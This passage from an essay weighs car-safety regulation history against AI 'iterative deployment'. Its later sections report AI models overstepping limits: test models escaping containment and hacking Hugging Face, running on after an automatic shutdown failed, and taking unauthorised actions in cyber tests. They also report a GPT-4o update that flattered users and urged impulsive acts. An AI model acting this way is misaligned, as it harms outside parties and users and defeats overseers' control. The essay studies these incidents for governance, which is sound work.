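Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, gives a more favourable account of such rules in *Moving Violations* (2019). He argues that performance standards steered innovation because carmakers had to develop the knowledge and equipment to pass the government's tests. Exhaust pollution is the clearest case. In 1970 Congress required cuts of about 90% in the main pollutants from new cars by the middle of the decade, which no manufacturer could then achieve in mass production. The government postponed the deadlines, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. Congress acted after the harm had appeared,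 as premise 3 says, but before carmakers had a remedy ready.

Safety standards usually came after manufacturers had already introduced the technology. Mashaw and Harfst examined the 18 passenger-car technologies that NHTSA both linked to its standards and credited with saving lives. All 18 were on the market before the relevant standard took effect, and 14 were already in at least half of new cars. A standard could at most bring these technologies to the remaining buyers sooner.

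### A before-and-after calculation

The simplest estimate of what the Act achieved applies the 1966 fatality rate to later traffic. According to the Federal Highway Administration, that rate was 5.50 deaths per 100 million miles, and Americans drove about 1.527 trillion miles in 1980. At the 1966 rate, about 84,000 people would have died in 1980. The actual number was 51,091, so the country apparently avoided about 33,000 deaths that year.

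But the rate had fallen for decades before the Act and might have kept falling without it. One can allow for this by extending the average yearly percentage change up to 1966 for another 14 years, though the result depends heavily on which year the trend starts from.

| Start of trend | Yearly change to 1966 | Expected deaths in 1980 | Share of the 33,000 explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | −3.2% | 53,000 | 94% |
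| 1950 | −1.7% | 66,000 | 55% |
| 1956 | −0.9% | 73,500 | 32% |
| 1961 | +2.3% | 115,000 | None |

The same official figures, used correctly, can give very different estimates of the Act's effect depending on the starting year. An opponent of regulation could start in 1921 and conclude that the Act did almost nothing, while a supporter could start in 1961, just before the rate turned upwards, and credit the Act with saving about 64,000 people in 1980, nearly twice the original estimate.

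Even the right trend would not isolate the effect of the Act, because so much else changed. The baby boomers began driving in the mid-1960s and were reaching their late twenties by 1975, an age at which people have far fewer fatal crashes than in adolescence. Kahane also mentions new Interstate highways, the growth of cities, more women driving to work, and the energy crisis, which brought a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit.

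### Riskier driving and lives saved

The economist Sam Peltzman made a more sophisticated projection in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He estimated how road deaths from 1947 to 1965 varied with income, speed, alcohol, the number of young drivers and other factors, and used the results to predict deaths up to 1972. The actual total was close to his prediction, but fewer car occupants and more pedestrians died than he expected. Peltzman concluded that drivers who felt better protected took more risks, which cancelled out the benefit of the rules.

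Leon Robertson, a public-health researcher, objected that Peltzman's national totals mixed regulated cars with vehicles that the standards did not cover. Robertson compared cars built before and after the standards and found fewer deaths among occupants and no matching rise in deaths among pedestrians. Robert Crandall and John Graham (1984) found signs of riskier driving, but not enough to cancel the safety gain. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied state belt laws and found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, with no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. Peltzman was right that safety equipment can change behaviour, but the later evidence suggests that riskier driving does not cancel the whole gain.

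Kahane avoids the problem of trends by starting from individual technologies. He takes NHTSA's estimates of how much each one reduces the risk of death in a given type of crash, and uses them with recorded deaths to calculate how many people would have died without it. Suppose 1,000 unbelted drivers die in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 technology. Energy-absorbing steering columns would have cut the deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Three-point belts, if everyone wore them, would have cut those by 42%, to 510, and airbags would have cut the remainder to 381. Kahane runs this calculation backwards, so he infers from 381 deaths in cars with all three devices that the devices saved another 619 people.

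All the technologies together saved an estimated 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, including 329,715 from seat belts, 79,989 from steering columns and 42,856 from frontal airbags. With the same driver on the same roads, the risk of death in an average vehicle was an estimated 56% lower in 2012 than in 1960. Everything else, including roads, medicine and changes in who drove, cut the risk by 57%. Combined, the two reductions left 19% of the 1960 risk (44% of 43%), which matches the 81% fall in deaths per mile among people in cars and light trucks.

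Kahane estimates that safer vehicles saved 4,540 lives in 1980, about a seventh of the 33,000 deaths apparently avoided that year. Many old cars were still on the road, and most people were not wearing seat belts. The Act therefore deserves little credit for the rapid improvement of its first 14 years, and the large savings from safer vehicles came later.

It is much less certain how many of the 613,501 people were saved by regulation, because the total includes lives saved by equipment that companies installed voluntarily. NHTSA's earlier estimate, for 1960 to 2002, was 328,551 lives saved, of which it attributed 44,483 to voluntary improvements and the rest to equipment covered by standards. Mashaw and Harfst object that companies would probably have kept installing much of the equipment in the second group without the standards. But some early "voluntary" equipment was not truly voluntary,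 such as the belt anchorages that followed New York's law. The number of lives saved by federal standards is probably well below NHTSA's figure but well above zero.

Kahane also assumes that people would have driven the same way without the equipment, so his method would miss the effect that Peltzman described. Cohen and Einav found little evidence that belts encourage careless driving, but they also found a smaller benefit from belts than NHTSA assumed, so the total of 613,501 may well be too high for that reason too.

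### The United States and other rich countries

The American fatality rate has improved little since the early 2010s. It was 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2011, rose to 1.38 in 2021 during the pandemic, and was back to about 1.10 in 2025, when 36,640 people died, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026). NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) estimates 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, a lower rate of 1.02.

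When the CDC compared 29 rich countries for 2019, the United States had the highest traffic death rate, at 11.1 per 100,000 people against an average of 4.8 in the others. Americans drive more, but that explains only part of the difference, since Britain's death rate per mile was about half the American one.

Leonard Evans, who spent most of his career as a researcher at General Motors, argued in *Traffic Safety* (2004) that the United States had once been among the safest countries per mile and fell behind because it concentrated on vehicles and neglected drivers' behaviour. The history of seat belt laws gives his argument some support. The Australian state of Victoria required people to wear belts in 1970, but no American state did until New York in 1984, though both places had the same kind of evidence and much the same belts. If American states had acted when Victoria did, and people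 had complied, the jump in lives saved after 1984 would presumably have come more than a decade earlier.

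## Whether learning through release works for AI

Premise 4 is that AI resembles cars in the ways that made learning through release work. The history of the car suggests five conditions for this kind of learning to work, though Hoffman does not list them himself.

1. People notice the failures. A crash leaves a wreck and usually a police report, although sound data on injuries came late.
2. Each failure is limited in scale. Road deaths come a few at a time, in tens of thousands of separate crashes a year.
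3. Somebody has a reason to fix the fault. Lawsuits, recalls and competition gave carmakers a reason, but a weak one where the danger lay in the basic design or the victims were pedestrians.
4. The fix reaches products already in use. Cars do badly here, because recalls repair faults but don't add new safety equipment to old cars.
5. Correction outpaces new risk. Cars usually passed this test per mile driven, but often failed it in total deaths.

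How AI compares with the car depends on whether the product is an agent, which carries out tasks on its own, or a chatbot talking to one person.

### A flattering update and eight lawsuits

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users noticed almost at once, and on 28 April OpenAI began restoring the earlier version. Carmakers in the 1960s had to get each recalled car into a garage, but OpenAI runs the model on its own computers and can change it for everyone.

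The same arrangement delivers faults as quickly as fixes. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time. A carmaker sells a bad design over months or years, so the first crashes can warn later buyers, but ChatGPT's users had no such warning.

Flattery is also hard to correct through the market, because users may like it. Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released it.

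On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and the states' examples may all be older than that. But the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new version's protections don't work as intended.

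These claims will be hard to prove. When MacPherson's wheel collapsed, anyone could look at the broken hickory. If a lonely person dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and the company holds most of the records. Kahane could estimate how many lives steering columns saved because American authorities record practically every road death, with details of the vehicle. There are no comparable records for chatbots, so hundreds of millions of people can use one for years without anyone establishing how much harm it does.

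Hoffman could fairly answer that the lawsuits are part of iterative deployment. People complained, OpenAI changed the product, and the courts will decide whether it changed enough. But the process can be very slow. Facebook launched in 2004 and Instagram in 2010, and their owner, Meta, agreed to stronger protections for children in August 2026, as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

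### Harm before release

OpenAI was cautious about releases at first. In 2019 it published GPT-2, an early text-writing model, in four sizes over nine months, holding back the largest while it watched for misuse. It released ChatGPT directly to the general public in November 2022 and learned a great deal from ordinary use. Both approaches make sense if the danger begins when outsiders get the model, but in 2026 the danger began before they had it.

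In July, OpenAI models under test broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). California has since sued. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents kept up the attack for about two and a half days, after weeks of warning signs that OpenAI had ignored or missed. It also says that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The closest equivalent for cars would be a prototype that left the test track and ran someone over before it went on sale.

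On 20 September another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

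Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had similar trouble. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had connected its own test to the internet on purpose. In 9 of 43 runs of that test, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training its unreleased models for several weeks.

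These failures took surprisingly long to notice. One of Anthropic's four cases dated from January 2026, and the company found it in August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. An OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics site in June, and the authorities heard about it in September. Car crashes are noticed much sooner. But Anthropic had records of a kind that carmakers never had, and when it then searched some 481 million transcripts, it found nothing else as serious.

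The damage so far seems modest. For instance, OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached individual patients' records in Australia. But hundreds of copies of a model can have the same fault and act on it together, whereas a car can hit only what is in its path. That makes it much harder to promise that the next AI failure will be small enough to learn from.

There is also some evidence that correction is falling behind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in documents about earlier models, and both were still there when more capable models went into testing. Engineers can usually put a better brake in next year's car, but AI developers can't count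 on a fix carrying over to the next model, because a more capable model may behave in new ways. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives this as a reason why safety arguments for AI are harder to make rigorous than those for aviation or nuclear power.

The same document calls for structured safety documentation before any company continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's current policy also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*; summarised in EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026). The company can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety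 systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

OpenAI learned all this from experience, and fairly quickly, but it did so by watching models that the public could not use. The company that gave Hoffman the term "iterative deployment" now wants evidence of safety before it continues training, let alone releases anything.

### Driverless cars

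Driverless cars are a useful intermediate case because they are both cars and AI, and companies have released them in steps that need official permission. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial service. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later California's regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said it had learned about the dragging from another government agency, not from Cruise. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars, and in 2024 it admitted filing a false report about the crash. General Motors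 stopped funding the service that December.

Cruise had an obvious motive to hide the worst part of the accident, and might well have done so if disclosure had been voluntary. Because Cruise needed a permit, the state could act within weeks, without first proving in court that the design was defective. The state's action affected only Cruise, and Waymo, Google's sister company, continued to carry passengers in the same city.

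Waymo's record is the best evidence that this kind of release can work. The company reports that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, with about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places. Its comparison relies partly on crash reports that the law requires. The mileage is too small for a reliable comparison of deaths. At the 2025 American rate of about 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary traffic would produce only one or two over that distance.

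If the injury figures are even roughly right, delaying driverless cars means more people get hurt. In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue that Congress made a deadly mistake when it failed to pass two bills on driverless cars that it took up in 2017. They point out that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, and they use the phrase "invisible graveyard" for the people a more welcoming policy might have saved.

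They concede that the bills would not have prevented all of those deaths, but the number is still misleading. It counts everyone who died on the roads, and hardly any of them could have been riding in a driverless car, because the technology was not ready and a federal law would not have changed that. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona even though a safety driver was at the wheel. Waymo did not open fully driverless rides to the general public until late 2020, and then only around Phoenix.

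Their underlying point still holds. A regulator who counts only the deaths a new machine causes, and ignores the ones it would prevent, will be too cautious. The argument is strongest for driverless cars, because they replace an activity whose death toll is well known. Most uses of AI have no such baseline. Frazier and Thierer can be so confident in 2026 largely because companies gathered the evidence street by street, under permits, and compared the results with human drivers.

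### How early should somebody check?

Dickinson would rely on general law, such as the rules on negligence, contract and fraud, which courts adapt case by case. He argues that legislatures cannot foresee how a technology will develop and that agencies struggle to update their rules. NHTSA's long gap in major new standards after 1974 fits his point about agencies. The cases against OpenAI are a fair test of his approach, since the states are using consumer-protection law and California is using its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, all of which predate ChatGPT. But these suits came after the harm. Plaintiffs can also use old laws to make very precautionary demands, as some of the eight states do in asking courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI until somebody can show that it is aligned with human values.

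The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less worried about timing. They regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity, whose effects will spread over decades because organisations change slowly and experiments can't be safely scaled up where mistakes kill people. Driverless cars took more than twenty years for that second reason. They want policy to concentrate on resilience, society's ability to absorb failures and recover, and they fear that drastic controls would do more harm than good. If they are right about the pace, society has a good chance of correcting problems in time. But they also expect the risks to come mainly from deployment, and the attack on Hugging Face came from a model in development. Resilience would still have helped, since an escaped agent has more trouble breaking into well-defended computers.

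In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) notes that a researcher or regulator can buy a car, take it apart and test it, but outsiders can't reproduce the largest AI models and know mostly what the companies choose to disclose about them. This makes failures harder to notice in AI than in cars. Hadfield therefore proposes a register. Developers would tell the government in confidence how they trained each frontier model, what tests they ran and what risks they know of, but would not have to pass any test. Commercial buyers could use only registered models, so the government could halt a dangerous one by suspending its registration. The register would give the government much more information with little burden on developers, but they would not have to register a model until they wanted to deploy it, which would have been too late for Hugging Face.

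Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would go further and require approval. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and calls for mandatory testing and audits, with the power to block or reverse a release that fails. Unlike new American cars, new airliners and medicines need official approval. Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, so it would regulate AI more like aircraft than cars.

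Amodei's reasoning for this position is closer to Hoffman's. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and detailed laws would probably have missed them, so Anthropic supported transparency rules first and binding ones once the dangers were clear. This is premise 3, except that evidence of danger is enough to justify binding rules before any disaster happens. Anthropic would gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, which is Dickinson's worry about established firms, but this doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

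OpenAI's leaders now want a limit on capability itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on a series of thresholds and to pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and tying the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't say where that threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

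Altman and Brockman want common rules because a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals. They say OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Ford's managers had a similar worry when they dropped their safety campaign in 1956.

Learning in steps can begin before a model is released. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to set safeguards now and strengthen them with experience, and to equip public bodies to evaluate models before deployment. Under such a system, the rules would be developed iteratively, as the models are.

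### What Hoffman says now

Hoffman has moved some way in the same direction. In *AI for All Americans* (Hoffman, 2026), published in September, he says that AI carries a "genuine existential risk". He applauds Amodei's call to slow the most powerful models and put independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Altman's agreement with much of it. He complains that these plans don't explain how ordinary Americans will benefit. He still rejects a complete moratorium, which he thinks would hand power to less accountable developers, especially in China.

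In January 2025, Hoffman's exception to iterative deployment was mainly for catastrophic misuse. Having evaluators inside the companies also look for models that cause trouble on their own, before the public uses them, would be a much bigger exception, and it would cover the products that the leading companies most want to build. His case for releasing ordinary chatbots early would largely stand.

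By December Hoffman sounded less keen on slowing down. *Reid Hoffman predicts a ‘cyber hurricane’ next year* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he expects a wave of cyberattacks in 2027 and wants more computing power and effort to go into defence. He pointed to attacks in October that heated supermarket refrigerators across France. France blames a unit tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denies it. Hoffman said he had no inside information but guessed that the attackers had used open-weight models stripped of their safety limits. If so, no company could have withdrawn the models as OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o, because anyone can keep a copy of a model whose weights are public. That would strengthen his January 2025 warning about publishing weights but weaken his general case for fixing problems after release.

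He also argued against slowing down, saying "It's not by slowing down we get better predictive abilities." He is probably right that a pause wouldn't help anyone predict what AI will be like in 2029. But OpenAI had a different reason for stopping training in September. It had found a hole in its containment and a shutdown that didn't work, and it wanted to repair both before running the models again.
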